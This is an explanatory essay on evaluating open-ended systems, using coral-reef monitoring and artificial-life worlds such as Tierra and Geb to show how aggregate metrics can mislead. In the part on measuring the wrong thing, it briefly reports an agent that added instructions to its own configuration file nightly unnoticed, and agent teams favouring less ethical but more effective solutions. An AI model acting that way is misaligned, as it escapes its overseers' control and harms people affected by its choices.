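# How to evaluate open-ended systems whose behaviour is too varied to interpret

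## Why good aggregate numbers can hide a failing system

An open-ended system keeps producing things that are new to an observer, with no fixed end point. The usual model is biological evolution, which has produced new organisms for billions of years without heading towards any particular one. Researchers in artificial life, the study of lifelike processes in software, have tried for decades to get the same effect from a computer, and machine-learning researchers have since adopted the idea to find new algorithms and agents. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, call this open-ended search. They contrast it with directed search, where a programmer sets an objective and the computer optimises it.

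A classic example is Tierra, a digital world that Thomas Ray described in 1991. Short computer programs live in a shared memory, and their only task is to survive and copy themselves. Ray wrote the first program by hand. Its descendants came to include two kinds of program that nobody had specified: parasites, which use other programs' copying code, and later hyperparasites, which exploit the parasites.

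A newer example is a population of language-model agents, which are language models that keep a memory and act through tools such as a mailbox or a code editor. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025) discusses MoltBook, a large community of such agents whose behaviour drifts over time and shifts with incentives, and OpenClaw, an agent program that people extend with add-on "skills". The paper treats both as early signs of what open-ended systems will do, but doesn't claim that either is fully open-ended.

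These terms apply to both Tierra and the agents. A run is one execution of the system from a given start. An artifact is a single product of a run. In Tierra it is a program, and in the newer case it is a skill or an agent. A lineage is an artifact together with its ancestors and descendants, so a Tierran parasite's lineage leads back to the program that Ray wrote. The observer is the person or model for whom an artifact counts as new or understandable.

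To decide whether an artifact is new, an evaluator has to compare it with earlier ones. This requires an archive of past artifacts and a behaviour descriptor, the list of features on which artifacts are compared. For Tierra, the descriptor might hold a program's length and whether it copies itself unaided. A parasite of 45 instructions, which needs a host to copy itself, would then count as new if the archive held only self-copiers of about 80 instructions. Adding a third feature would make some programs that had looked identical count as different, while removing one might make the parasite look the same as the other programs.

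All this works for a handful of artifacts, but a long run produces far more than anyone can read. Evaluators therefore use aggregate metrics, single numbers that summarise many artifacts or a whole run, such as the count of living programs or the average score of a thousand agents. Most are also proxies, which are measurable quantities used in place of the one that matters.

Proxies enter open-ended systems early, in the incentive that drives the search. Ecoffet and colleagues separate this explicit incentive (survive and reproduce, say) from the experimenter's ideal objective (intelligence, say). The incentive is nearly always a direct translation of the objective in directed search, but in open-ended search it is often a guess about what pressure will lead there. So a run can do very well by its own incentive while its builder learns little about whether it is moving toward the objective.

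### The coral-reef analogy

Divers can survey a coral reef, for example, and find plenty of living coral and many species even if nobody knows what keeps the coral alive. The coral might depend on a dozen kinds of grazing fish or on only one, and the survey results would look the same in both cases until that one grazer disappeared.

Reef scientists use sound survey measures and don't rely on any single one. *YH-MINER* (2025), a paper on automated reef surveys, treats live coral cover and species composition as the core parameters of monitoring, the first for quantity and the second for quality. Coral cover is the share of the surveyed area that living coral occupies. The Australian Institute of Marine Science, or AIMS (2026), calls hard coral cover "one indicator of reef condition", and its long-term programme also estimates bleaching and counts coral-eating starfish, coral trout and sharks.

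Even so, a good figure can mislead by measuring the wrong thing, by hiding what matters in an average, or by being accurate now without predicting the future. Reef science has a well-documented case of each, and the remedies differ.

### Measuring the wrong thing

Jamaica's reefs were among the best studied in the world when they collapsed. Hughes (1994), in *Catastrophes, Phase Shifts, and Large-Scale Degradation of a Caribbean Coral Reef*, used 17 years of annual censuses to describe the collapse. Surveys along more than 300 km of coast in 1977–1980 found that coral covered an average of 52% of the seabed and fleshy macroalgae (seaweeds) covered 4%. When divers repeated the surveys in 1990–1993, coral had fallen to 3% and macroalgae had risen to 92%.

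Overfishing, the cause that matters most here, had begun before the first of those surveys. By the late 1960s, trapping had cut the weight of fish on the north-coast reefs by up to 80%, and by 1973 about 1,800 canoes were setting traps there, two to three times the sustainable number. Many of the lost fish were grazers that kept seaweed off the coral. Yet from the 1950s to the 1970s the reefs appeared healthy, with high coral cover, diverse bottom-dwelling life and little seaweed.

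One species of sea urchin, *Diadema antillarum*, had taken over the grazing. Overfishing almost certainly helped, since fish are its main predators and compete with it for algae. In 1980 Hurricane Allen smashed the shallow corals, but even then the reef seemed to cope. A burst of algae disappeared within months, young corals settled, and coral cover rose slowly for three years. Then in 1983 a disease specific to *Diadema* killed 99% of the urchins, reducing them from about 9 per square metre to 0.09. With few grazing fish left to replace them, seaweed spread at every depth and smothered most of the coral that the hurricane had spared.

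Suppose ten species each do a tenth of the grazing on one reef, while a single species does 90% of it on another. The two reefs have the same total grazing and the same coral cover. Then a disease kills 99% of one species, which happens to be the dominant grazer on the second reef. The first reef loses 9.9% of its grazing and the second loses 89.1%. A breakdown of grazing by species would have revealed the second reef's greater risk beforehand, but coral cover and total grazing could not have.

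Jamaica is a case of measuring the wrong thing, rather than just bad luck, because much of the right information existed. Fisheries researchers had documented the loss of fish years earlier. Hughes concludes that the reefs were already extensively damaged by the late 1970s, though few people recognised it at the time.

*Coral-reef catastrophe*, which appeared under the names of Hodgson, Ogden and Hughes himself, is a comment on Hughes's article. It questions his account of the causes, objecting that the monitoring design seems to have excluded at least one potentially important cause. The objection does not affect the before-and-after figures, and Hughes has some independent support for the role of fishing, since another researcher had found far more urchins on overfished reefs than on pristine ones across the Caribbean. But the objection is fair, and it applies to any monitoring programme,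 because even seventeen years of careful data cannot rule out a cause that nobody recorded.

The same mistake is easy to make with agents. Sheth and colleagues relay reports that OpenClaw passed 300,000 users within 60 days of launch and that its public registry grew to more than 5,400 skills. These numbers show fast growth, but a security audit in the same period identified 512 vulnerabilities in the registry. In another reported case, an OpenClaw agent set up a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and people noticed the change in its behaviour only two weeks later. Tracking the number of users or skills would not have revealed that change.

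Measuring performance instead of growth doesn't help either. Anthropic, an AI company, reports on its Alignment Science Blog that teams of AI agents find solutions that are less ethical but more effective, so an evaluator who scored only effectiveness would record an improvement.

### Averaging away what matters

Sometimes an evaluation measures the right quantity, but adding up the measurements hides a problem. In the Great Barrier Reef, for example, a combined figure can hide differences among regions and among kinds of coral.

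Coral cover in the northern and central regions rose strongly after 2021, and in the north it peaked in 2024 before a mass bleaching event later that year. DIVE Magazine's *Great Barrier Reef coral cover declines sharply from record high* attributes the decline AIMS reported in 2025 mostly to heat stress, and partly to cyclones and outbreaks of coral-eating starfish. The survey team calls this the largest single-year decline in four decades of monitoring in Good Good Good's *Late summer monsoon leads to 'signs of recovery' in Great Barrier Reef*.

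The next survey covered 121 reefs between August 2025 and June 2026. AIMS's *Annual Summary Report of Coral Reef Condition 2025/26* (2026) gives these averages for hard coral cover:

| Region | 2025 | 2026 | Long-term average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern | 30.0% | 35.1% | 27.0% |
| Central | 28.6% | 31.6% | 20.0% |
| Southern | 26.9% | 26.4% | 29.3% |

The simple mean of the three regions rises from 28.5% to 31.0%, above the long-term mean of 25.4% calculated the same way. This hides the fact that the southern region is below its own long-term average and did not recover. AIMS avoids this by reporting the regions separately, but the regional figures are also averages and can hide differences between reefs. Across all the reefs, 28% gained coral, 56% showed no net change and 16% lost some.

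Cover also adds together corals that respond very differently to heat. AIMS found that the 2024 losses at its permanent sites were mostly of *Acropora*, a group of corals that grow fast and bleach easily. Their growth can raise a reef's total cover within a few years, and the next hot summer can reverse the gain. Two imaginary reefs could each have 35% cover, one with 25 points of *Acropora* and 10 of hardier corals, and the other with the reverse. If a heatwave kills 60% of the *Acropora* and 10% of the rest, the first reef drops to 19% and the second to 26.5%, a difference that could not be predicted from their total cover.

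How much does it matter, in general, that an average runs over unlike places? Allen, Bruno and colleagues (2016), in *Among-site variability in the stochastic dynamics of East African coral reefs*, put a number on it. They took 22 years of surveys from 20 reefs in Kenya and Tanzania and fitted a statistical model in which each site's mix of coral, macroalgae and everything else depends on its mix in the previous year, on random events, and on a lasting peculiarity of the site. They then asked how much of the long-term spread would remain if all sites were alike:

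ρ = √( |Σ*| / |Σ* + Z*| )

Σ* describes how much a single site varies over time, Z* describes how much sites differ from one another, and the bars denote the determinant, which measures the overall size of the spread. If Σ* were the 2 × 2 identity matrix and Z* were twice that, the determinants of Σ* and Σ* + Z* would be 1 and 9, and ρ would be √(1/9), or one third. The team found roughly the same value in the real data, so differences among sites contributed more to the variability than changes over time did.

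The team could identify a few sites where coral cover has a very low long-term probability of falling below 10%, a level that some researchers regard as important for keeping a reef functioning. A regional average would have hidden those differences between sites. Similarly, an average over lineages in an open-ended system would hide that some are thriving while others are close to dying out.

An average can also leave out how things are arranged in space. *Zigzag Persistence for Coral Reef Resilience Using a Stochastic Spatial Model* (McDonald, Neuhausler and colleagues, 2022) examined photographs, taken between 2009 and 2022, of two one-square-metre patches of reef at Rarotonga in the Cook Islands. The two patches had similar coral cover at the start and again at the end, when it was about 40% in both. The researchers marked the coral in each photograph on a grid, joined neighbouring coral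 squares into clusters, and tracked when each cluster appeared and disappeared. In one patch a single large cluster lasted throughout, while in the other many small clusters gradually merged.

The example of two square metres of seabed shows that records with equal cover at the start and end can have quite different histories in between. It is an illustration rather than a finding about reefs.

### Right today, no guide to tomorrow

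A better measurement would have helped in Jamaica, but in other cases no measurement of the present state is enough to predict what comes next, because the same state can lead to more than one outcome.

To study this, McDonald and colleagues simulated a reef as a grid of 25 by 25 squares, each holding coral, macroalgae or turf (short algae). At each step, a square can change according to its surroundings. Coral spreads onto neighbouring turf, and macroalgae spread onto neighbouring turf and coral. Coral also dies naturally, leaving turf behind, and fish graze macroalgae back to turf at a rate called g. In most of the simulations, only the eight adjacent squares count as neighbours.

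Macroalgae win when g is below 0.52, and coral wins when it is above 0.55. Between those values, the outcome depends on chance. The team set g to 0.53 and started simulations with equal numbers of coral, turf and macroalgae squares in a random layout. About half ended with coral dominant and half with macroalgae dominant, and some took up to 1,000 steps to settle. Averaging such runs may be even more misleading. If 50 runs ended with 70% coral and 50 with none (invented figures again), the mean would be 35%, even though no run ended near that level.

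Layout matters too. With g still at 0.53 and coral on 15% of the squares, the team compared 100 simulations that began with the coral scattered and 100 that began with it in one central clump. The scattered coral grew, while the clumped coral dwindled. Turf made up 77% of the neighbours of a scattered coral square but only 11% in the clump, so the clump had little room to spread. Where macroalgae are abundant, the advantage seems to reverse, because a clump exposes less of its edge to attack. The team's model predicts that the Rarotonga patch with one large cluster is more likely to lose its coral than the other patch, though they say they would need finer data to justify the prediction.

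Aggregate numbers can still be informative. In the same simulations, coral and macroalgae cover alone over the first 100 steps could give an early indication of which would dominate. Allen and colleagues likewise found that a snapshot of a real site is informative about its long-term condition. However, their model gives each site one long-run distribution, so it cannot represent a reef with two possible end states. Snapshots are probably a decent guide for a system that stays within one regime but a poor one near a tipping point, and an evaluator often doesn't know which case applies.

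Population size can also have a tipping point. Ten years after the die-off, *Diadema* had not recovered in Jamaica. The survivors were large and well fed, but Hughes suggests they may have been too far apart to spawn successfully. *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) applies the same idea to software. In its mathematical model, agents that collaborate strongly enough can keep growing in number once there are enough of them, while a smaller population of identical agents declines. Growth can therefore begin without any individual agent becoming more capable. This result comes from a model, not from observing a real population, but it is a reason to be wary of assuming that a rising headcount means better agents, or that a growing population would recover from a large loss.

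The problem is worse for open-ended systems, because the formal definition many researchers use requires, among other things, that later artifacts be unpredictable to an observer who has stopped learning. Sheth and colleagues describe what this means for safety checks. Let the estimated risk of an artifact be the harm an observer expects from it, given everything seen so far, and let ε be the highest acceptable risk. A check fails over time when an earlier artifact's estimated risk is below ε and a later one's is above it. With ε at 0.01, an agent rated at 0.002 in the first week passes, but its descendant rated at 0.03 in the fortieth week does not. The first rating may have been entirely correct, but it applied only to the first agent.

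### Where the analogy breaks

An experimenter can log, copy and restart an artificial run, but not a reef. Nobody can return to Jamaica in 1982, restore the fish and let the disease arrive again. In a system like Tierra, an experimenter can save the whole memory, remove one kind of program and watch what happens to the others. Ecoffet and colleagues propose forking runs in this way, with a new random seed for each copy, to see how far they diverge. In principle, then, an experimenter can find out what an artificial system depends on before it collapses.

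In other respects the artificial case is harder. Reef surveyors have been able to use the same categories for decades because they are still surveying coral. An open-ended system keeps producing new kinds of thing, and eventually the behaviour descriptor won't cover some of them. Developers also select systems on their metrics, whereas a reef doesn't grow towards whatever surveyors measure. A metric used for selection tends to stop tracking what it was meant to measure, which is known as Goodhart's law.

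Restarting also has limits. Sheth and colleagues warn that reproducing the state of an open-ended AI system at a given moment is much harder than for a conventional one, partly because it means recreating the system's internal states and the feedback it was getting from its surroundings. Tierra's surroundings fit inside the computer that runs it, but no saved copy of an agent with a mailbox includes the people and websites it has been dealing with.

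## Choose the observer, the outputs and the time span

Before measuring anything, an evaluator has to write down who the observer is, which artifacts and features to record, and what period to cover. Changing any of these can change the verdict on the same run from open-ended to stagnant. An expert on Tierra will find fewer of its programs surprising than a newcomer will. A log of program lengths doesn't record what the programs do to each other. A run that looks inventive for a day may repeat itself for the rest of the year.

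*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) gives the most explicit definition. A system is open-ended, from the perspective of a given observer, if and only if the sequence of artifacts it produces is both novel and learnable. (This is Edward Hughes of Google DeepMind, not the Hughes who described Jamaica's reefs.)

### The two conditions

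Suppose a system produces artifacts one after another. An observer who has seen the first t of them uses a statistical model to predict any later artifact, T. The loss ℓ(t, T) measures how bad that prediction is, and E[ ] is the average over the system's randomness.

The novelty condition is:

∀t, ∀T > t, ∃T′ > T: E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

If the observer stops learning at any point, every artifact produced after that is eventually followed by one that the observer predicts less accurately.

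The learnability condition is:

∀T, ∀t < T, ∀t′ with t < t′ < T: E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

That is, an observer who has seen more of the history always predicts a given artifact better than one who has seen less.

Here is an invented set of average losses:

| Artifacts seen | Loss on artifact 40 | Loss on artifact 50 | Loss on artifact 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| 20 | 3.5 | 4.6 | 6.1 |
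| 30 | 2.1 | 3.3 | 4.9 |

The losses increase along each row, which fits novelty, and decrease down each column, which fits learnability. Novelty would fail if the bottom row were 2.1, 2.1, 2.1 and stayed at 2.1 for later artifacts, because an observer that had seen 30 artifacts would find later ones no harder to predict. Learnability would fail if the last column were 7.5 throughout, because the extra history would not help the observer predict artifact 60.

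The evaluator fills in such a table by saving a copy of the observer after 10, 20 and 30 artifacts and having each frozen copy predict the same later artifacts. Without the saved copies, the evaluator has only one loss per artifact, from an observer that keeps improving. If those losses stay flat, the artifacts may be getting harder as fast as the observer learns, or nothing may be changing. Hughes and colleagues add that averaging over identical copies of the system approximates the expected loss, so a single run gives only a rough table.

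Novelty tolerates dips. A row of 5.0, 4.2 and 7.5 still fits, because a harder artifact follows the easy one. Learnability allows no exceptions, which Hughes and colleagues admit is rather strict. They suggest a weaker version:

P(ℓ(t′, T) ≥ ℓ(t, T)) < δ

With δ set at 0.1, the longer history must fail to help less than 10% of the time.

No finite table can prove novelty, though. Artifact 60 is the hardest in every row above, and only a later artifact could be harder. Every finite record has a hardest artifact, so in practice an evaluator can only check whether losses keep reaching new highs, including near the end of the record.

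### The noisy television

An agent that seeks out whatever it predicts badly can get stuck in front of a television showing random noise, since it can never predict the next frame. Hughes and colleagues use this example to show why they need both conditions.

A single pixel is white or black with equal probability in each frame, and the loss is −log₂ of the probability that the observer gave to the colour that appeared. An observer who starts out 90% confident of white has an average loss of 1.74 bits. After some frames its confidence drops to 60% and the loss to 1.03 bits, and eventually they reach 50% and 1 bit. The observer learns, but if it is frozen at any stage, its expected loss is the same for the next frame as for the millionth, so the outputs are not novel. Hughes and colleagues describe the novelty as disappearing once the observer has learned the distribution, but read strictly,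 their formula rules it out from the start.

If a remote control periodically switches the television to a random channel, the observer may be surprised at each switch, but the earlier channels have no connection with the next one. Watching a hundred of them doesn't help the observer predict the hundred-and-first, so learnability fails. Hughes and colleagues say only that the observer "may" experience novelty here, and they are right to be cautious. Averaged over all the channels that could come up, every frame after the next switch is equally hard to predict, so strict novelty fails too.

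### A weaker definition, and what both leave out

*A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2023) gives a much weaker definition. Under it, an observer considers a process open-ended if, after any given time, the process will eventually generate something new by that observer's own standard. The number of distinct artifacts therefore grows without limit. The definition has no learnability condition, so random noise qualifies if the observer counts every frame as new.

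Sigaud and colleagues point out that their definition lets in some trivial cases, such as an agent whose goals are to count to 1, then to 2, then to 3, or one that aims for speeds closer and closer to its maximum. Counting would fail the stricter definition as soon as the observer worked out the rule, because the observer could then predict every goal. To exclude such cases, they suggest using a more demanding observer or requiring new kinds of goals rather than more goals of the same kind. Their definition is easier to apply than the stricter one because it needs only a yes or no for each artifact, but the verdict depends entirely on the observer's standard for "new".

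Neither definition requires the system to get better at anything. Sigaud and colleagues call this the main limitation of their own, and Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, object that an agent can keep producing novel and learnable behaviour without acquiring information that improves its performance. They propose an alternative for bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly picks an action and receives a noisy reward. Their central quantity is the "bit-equivalent" of a reward level ρ:

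B_ρ = inf I(θ; A), over all ways of choosing A whose expected reward is at least ρ

Here θ stands for the unknown facts about the environment, A for the action, and I for the information they share. B_ρ is the least an agent must know about the environment to earn ρ on average. An environment is open-ended if some agent can keep this quantity growing, on average, in proportion to time.

A fixed set of actions rules that out. Picking one action out of 1,024 takes at most 10 bits, however many other facts the agent collects. Zhu and Van Roy also construct an environment that qualifies, in which the agent chooses any finite set of items from an endless list. Most items have negative value, so the agent can always gain by learning about more of them. The paper's proofs cover only bandits, which are very different from Tierra or a community of language-model agents. But the objection applies more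 widely, and evaluators who care about capability have to measure that separately.

### Who is watching

Hughes and colleagues illustrate the observer's role with a system that designs aircraft. A mouse might find the designs new but could not grasp the principles behind them. A superintelligent alien that knows a great deal about aerospace would understand the designs but find nothing new in them. A human student of aerospace engineering would be surprised by the designs and able to learn from them, so the system is open-ended for the student but not for the mouse or the alien.

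Another example is AlphaZero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. An observer who already knows the perfect strategy and tracks how often AlphaZero wins against it never sees anything novel. An average player is surprised earlier in AlphaZero's training than an expert is, but eventually can no longer learn anything from the program's unusual style.

Whether a system is open-ended also depends on the observer's memory. Someone who reads Wikipedia in order of difficulty may find it open-ended for a long time. Once their memory is full, they start forgetting earlier articles, and a reader who has forgotten what a derivative is will find the article on the chain rule harder. A longer history no longer helps them, so learnability fails even though Wikipedia hasn't changed.

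The observer can be a panel of people, a statistical model that learns during the run, or a trained language model standing in for human judges. For any observer, Hughes and colleagues insist on fixing the loss function in advance, without any knowledge of the system. Otherwise an observer could ignore the real artifacts, make up a fascinating sequence, and call the system open-ended on that basis.

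### What goes into the record

The loss function also determines which features count. In an example from Hughes and colleagues, a research student judging another lab's papers ignores the font and pays close attention to a new method. When evaluators instead measure novelty as distance from an archive, the behaviour descriptor determines which features count.

Suppose that a run resembling Tierra has four checkpoints, and that the most common program at each is as follows (the data are invented):

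| Checkpoint | Length | Copies itself unaided | When a parasite calls its copying code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | Yes | The parasite reproduces |
| 2 | 80 | Yes | The call fails |
| 3 | 80 | Yes | The call copies the host instead |
| 4 | 80 | Yes | The host erases the parasite |

If the descriptor includes only length and self-copying, all four programs count as identical and nothing new has appeared since the first checkpoint. If we add the response to parasites, the same run produces a new kind of program at every checkpoint.

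Adding features to the descriptor doesn't always improve it. If it included the exact time each program was created, every program would count as new, and any run would get a high novelty score. This is a good reason to choose the descriptor before seeing the results. It's also a reason to store the complete programs, so that anyone who later thinks of a better descriptor can apply it to the whole run and report both results.

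### Three kinds of novelty

A count of new artifacts counts a slightly shorter program and the first parasite equally. *Defining and Simulating Open-Ended Novelty* (Banzhaf, Baumgaertner and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes them by how much of the evaluator's description has to change. The model is the current description of the system's kinds of entity, their properties and their relationships. The meta-model is the set of concepts available for writing that description, much as a map's key lists the symbols the map can use.

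Taylor's *Routes to Open-Endedness in Evolutionary Systems* adopts this scheme but renames the categories, because "innovation" and "emergence" have many other meanings. The examples in the table assume a model in which every program copies itself, and a meta-model that covers individual programs and the relationships between them.

| Taylor's term | Term used by Banzhaf and colleagues | What has to change | Example |
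|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | Variation | Nothing | A self-copier with 79 instructions instead of 80 |
| Expansive | Innovation | The model | The first parasite |
| Transformational | Emergence | The meta-model | Programs that can reproduce only as a group |

In *Innovation, Variation, and Emergence in an Automata Chemistry* (2020), Stepney and Hickinbotham found all three kinds of novelty in Stringmol, a simulation in which strings of symbols act as both molecules and programs, and copiers and parasites evolve. Stringmol's self-modifying code could exploit some of these novelties, while others were visible only to an outside observer.

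The counts depend on whether variation qualifies as open-ended, and researchers disagree about this. Banzhaf and colleagues regard variation as the normal activity of any changing system and don't count it. Taylor counts it if the new forms are adaptive, because even a fixed space of possibilities can be too large for evolution to exhaust within the lifetime of the universe.

They also use different baselines. Banzhaf and colleagues compare each novelty with the current model, which they update during the run, whereas Taylor compares it with the model the evaluator had at the start. Suppose five different kinds of program group appear in one run, each able to reproduce only as a unit. Under the updated baseline, the first group is an emergence and the next four are innovations, while under Taylor's all five are transformational novelties. A graph of the most important kind of novelty would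 go flat after the first group under the updated baseline, but keep rising under Taylor's. Taylor's choice seems better for comparing early and late parts of a run, because the standard stays the same.

### How long the verdict lasts

Hughes and colleagues call a system finitely open-ended if it meets their conditions up to some time horizon, and infinitely open-ended if it does so on any timescale. Their example is AdA, an agent that Google DeepMind trained in a simulated 3D world with 25 billion possible task variants. Training prioritised the tasks from which the agent could learn most. The artifacts are saved versions of the agent. A person trying to predict what each version can do would keep seeing new abilities at first, but novelty starts to level off after about a month of training. Hughes and colleagues attribute this to the limited variety of tasks and the limited size of the agent's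 neural network.

The estimate of a month is based on the published training results, not on a test of how well people predicted AdA's abilities. It also depends on the hardware, since training would reach the plateau sooner on a faster computer. An evaluator should therefore record the amount of computation and the number of artifacts along with the elapsed time.

Sigaud and colleagues acknowledge that no one can observe infinite open-endedness, because that would mean waiting forever. They suggest plotting the number of novel goals an agent has discovered and extrapolating the curve. The agent counts as open-ended if the curve keeps rising, even logarithmically, but not if it levels off.

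A system that will keep finding new goals forever can be hard to tell apart from one that will level off. For example, one agent might find 50 goals in its first 100 hours and 10 more each time the running time doubles, for totals of 50, 60, 70 and 80 at 100, 200, 400 and 800 hours. Another agent might also start with 50 but have a ceiling of 150, and close a tenth of the remaining gap with each doubling, for totals of 50, 60, 69 and 77. Only the first agent will keep finding new goals forever, but a little noise in the counts would hide the difference.

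Banzhaf and colleagues doubt that any physical system could produce novelty without end. If it takes ten entities to make one at the next level of organisation, an entity six levels up needs a million basic ones, and a computer soon runs out of memory. They therefore distinguish theoretical open-endedness from effective open-endedness, which means producing enough open-ended events for the purpose at hand. An evaluator can only demonstrate effective open-endedness, so the verdict needs an end date, as does a judgement that a system is safe.

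### Can anyone quantify open-endedness?

In a later paper on Stringmol, Stepney and Hickinbotham argue that measuring open-endedness is the wrong goal, and they would rather study the mechanisms that produce novelty. An open-ended system will eventually move outside whatever model describes its behaviour, and any measure based on that model will then fail to capture the new behaviour.

Stepney and Hickinbotham's evidence comes from eight long runs of Stringmol, originally meant to test whether spatial structure protects copiers from parasites. It did, but the runs also produced a range of unexpected defences. *Editorial Introduction to the 2024 Special Issue on Open-Ended Evolution* (Channon, Bedau and colleagues, 2024) describes how the analysis began with measures that would work on any system, then moved to measures designed for particular innovations in Stringmol. Stepney and Hickinbotham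 expect every study of open-endedness to need both stages.

Hughes and colleagues disagree. They reply that open-endedness becomes an objective property once the observer is fixed, and that people can then prove theorems about it and test it by experiment. If the observers of interest are human, for example, an experimenter can measure how well people predict the system. They also leave open whether all reasonable observers would eventually agree if their predictions came to approximate Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that weighs every computable explanation of the data.

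This is a good answer to the worry that open-endedness is merely subjective, but a weaker one to the objection about models. A learning observer can revise its expectations, but it can't learn about features missing from its input. In the invented run above, an observer that received only data on program lengths and self-copying would soon predict everything perfectly and conclude that the run had stagnated. *TerraLingua* (2026), a paper on communities of language-model agents, traces many disagreements over definitions to the same difficulty: researchers must specify entities and dimensions in advance, while open-ended systems produce novelty along dimensions that nobody fully anticipated.

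In practice the two sides are closer than they seem, since Stepney and Hickinbotham use many measurements too. A reasonable compromise is to keep one fixed measure throughout, so that early and late results remain comparable, and to add specific measures as unexpected behaviour turns up. The evaluator should label these as later additions, because someone who has already seen the results can always find a feature that makes a run look novel.

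### What to fix and log before the run starts

- **Observer:** Record its prior knowledge, memory limit and learning method, and decide when to save frozen copies of it.
- **Loss function:** Fix it before seeing any output, along with the tolerance δ if using the weaker learnability condition.
- **Artifacts:** Define what counts as one artifact and how often to save it. Store complete artifacts wherever possible, not just their scores.
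- **Behaviour descriptor:** List its features and the smallest difference that counts as new.
- **Starting model:** Write down the kinds of entity and the concepts that the evaluator expects, and say whether later novelties will be compared with this model or an updated one.
- **Period:** Set an end point in artifacts, computation and elapsed time, and decide in advance what will count as a plateau.
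- **Repeats:** Choose the number of runs, and log the random seed and software version for each.

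## Count new things that last, and compare with a neutral control

Counting the new artifacts in a run's record doesn't show whether anything interesting is happening, because mutation keeps making new artifacts either way. For example, if a program has 80 instructions and is written in a language with 32 possible instructions, changing one instruction gives 80 × 31 = 2,480 possible programs, each with thousands of neighbours of its own. Most of them are broken or do exactly what the original did. A run could work through them for years without getting anywhere, while its count of new artifacts kept rising.

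The count therefore needs a filter. In the early 1990s Mark Bedau and Norman Packard suggested crediting each innovation for how long it persists, and later work compared that time with how long it would persist by chance. The resulting measures are called evolutionary activity statistics.

### How evolutionary activity works

*A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics* (Bedau, Snyder and Packard, 1998) describes the version of this method that most later work builds on. The evaluator first chooses the components, which are the units whose survival the statistics will track. A component can be a gene, a genotype (an organism's full set of genes) or a species, so it may be smaller or larger than an artifact.

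Each component i has a counter, a_i(t). While the component exists, the counter equals the number of time steps at which it has existed so far. If the component is absent at time t, the counter reads zero. Three figures summarise the counters:

- D(t), the diversity, is here just the number of components present.
- A_cum(t), the total activity, is the sum of all the counters.
- Mean activity is A_cum(t) / D(t).

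A component can also last through luck, so the evaluator needs a neutral control, which Bedau and colleagues call a neutral shadow. The control has the same mutation rate as the real run. Each birth in the real run triggers a birth in the control from a random parent, and each death triggers the death of a random organism in the control, so any component that lasts there does so by chance.

Bedau and colleagues used the control to find the level of activity at which luck stops being a good explanation. Their "new activity" adds up the counters in a narrow band around that level and divides by D(t). It is meant to catch components that have just proved themselves. Channon, in *A procedure for testing for Tokyo Type 1 Open-Ended Evolution* (2024), subtracts the control from each component separately:

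normalised activity = time steps present in the real run − time steps present in the control

In practice evaluators often save snapshots at intervals and count those instead of time steps. Suppose four components are present at the sixth snapshot of a run (the data are invented):

| Component | Snapshots in real run | Snapshots in control | Normalised activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 6 | 2 | 4 |
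| Q | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| R | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| S | 2 | 3 | −1 |

P and Q have lasted equally long, but Q lasts just as well with selection switched off, so its survival is not evidence that selection favours it. S is a common mutation that keeps reappearing although selection tends to remove it. Subtracting the neutral control's count reduces the total from 17 to 5.

Channon uses the size of the most negative value, here 1, as the threshold for luck, and P and R exceed it. If P crossed the threshold some time ago and R has only just crossed it, new activity is R's value of 2 divided by the 4 components present, or 0.5.

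The last step is to look at the long-term trends and assign a class. Bedau and colleagues had three classes, and Channon later divided the third:

| Class | Adaptive activity | Diversity | New activity | Mean activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Bounded | Zero | Zero |
| 2 | Bounded | Bounded | Positive | Bounded |
| 3a | Unbounded | Unbounded | Positive | Bounded |
| 3b | Unbounded | Bounded | Positive | Unbounded |
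| 3c | Unbounded | Unbounded | Positive | Unbounded |

### Fossils and digital worlds

*A Comparison of Evolutionary Activity in Artificial Evolving Systems* (Bedau, Snyder and colleagues, 1997) applied an early form of the statistics to the fossil record and two digital worlds, Evita and Bugs. In Evita, programs copy themselves on a grid, much as in Tierra but without parasites, and a program can only do better by copying itself faster. In Bugs, agents look for food using a table of movement rules. Total activity kept rising in the fossil record but not in either digital world.

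Bugs shows how a ceiling can arise. Its food lies in small blocks of nine squares, and strategies improve mainly by visiting more squares of a block in a repeating cycle. A strategy that already visits all nine cannot improve further in this way.

The 1998 study added Echo, a world designed by John Holland in which agents fight, trade and mate. Echo's neutral control fell into class 1, Echo itself into class 2 and the fossil record into class 3. The comparison is a little uneven, because nobody can rerun the history of life with selection switched off. Bedau and colleagues instead assumed that a family of organisms has to be fairly successful to leave fossils at all, so the record is already filtered for success. That seems reasonable for families, but it means that life's place in class 3 depends on an assumption rather than on an actual control like Echo's.

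### Geb passes, and its author doubts the test

*Passing the ALife test* (Channon, 2001) reported that Geb was the first self-contained artificial system to reach class 3. Geb is a virtual world of at most 400 organisms, which can move, turn, reproduce and kill. Each has a neural network that grows according to rules in its genome. Much of the genome has no effect, so the components Channon tracked were the rules an organism uses while its network develops, not whole genotypes. He ignored the parts of each rule that often mutate without consequence.

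The run Channon describes in detail lasted six million time steps and included more than 580 million reproductions. Mean activity grew much faster than in the control, and new activity stayed positive. Diversity could not grow indefinitely in such a small population, so Geb fell into class 3b. Seventeen of the 20 runs gave similar results. Two others effectively died out, and in the last one a mutation spread that made organisms stop reproducing and only turn around trying to kill. Channon attributes all three failures to the small population.

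He then looked for faults in the test and found two. One is that the control starts as a copy of the real run, but after millions of steps its population has drifted to quite different genomes, in which a mutation is less likely to produce anything useful, so the comparison is no longer fair.

The other fault is using the mean, because one component that never dies is enough to make mean activity grow forever. If one of ten components has lasted a million steps and the other nine have lasted ten steps each, the mean is 100,009 and the median is 10. A million steps later, if the nine have been replaced by new components that have also lasted ten steps each, the mean has roughly doubled and the median is still 10.

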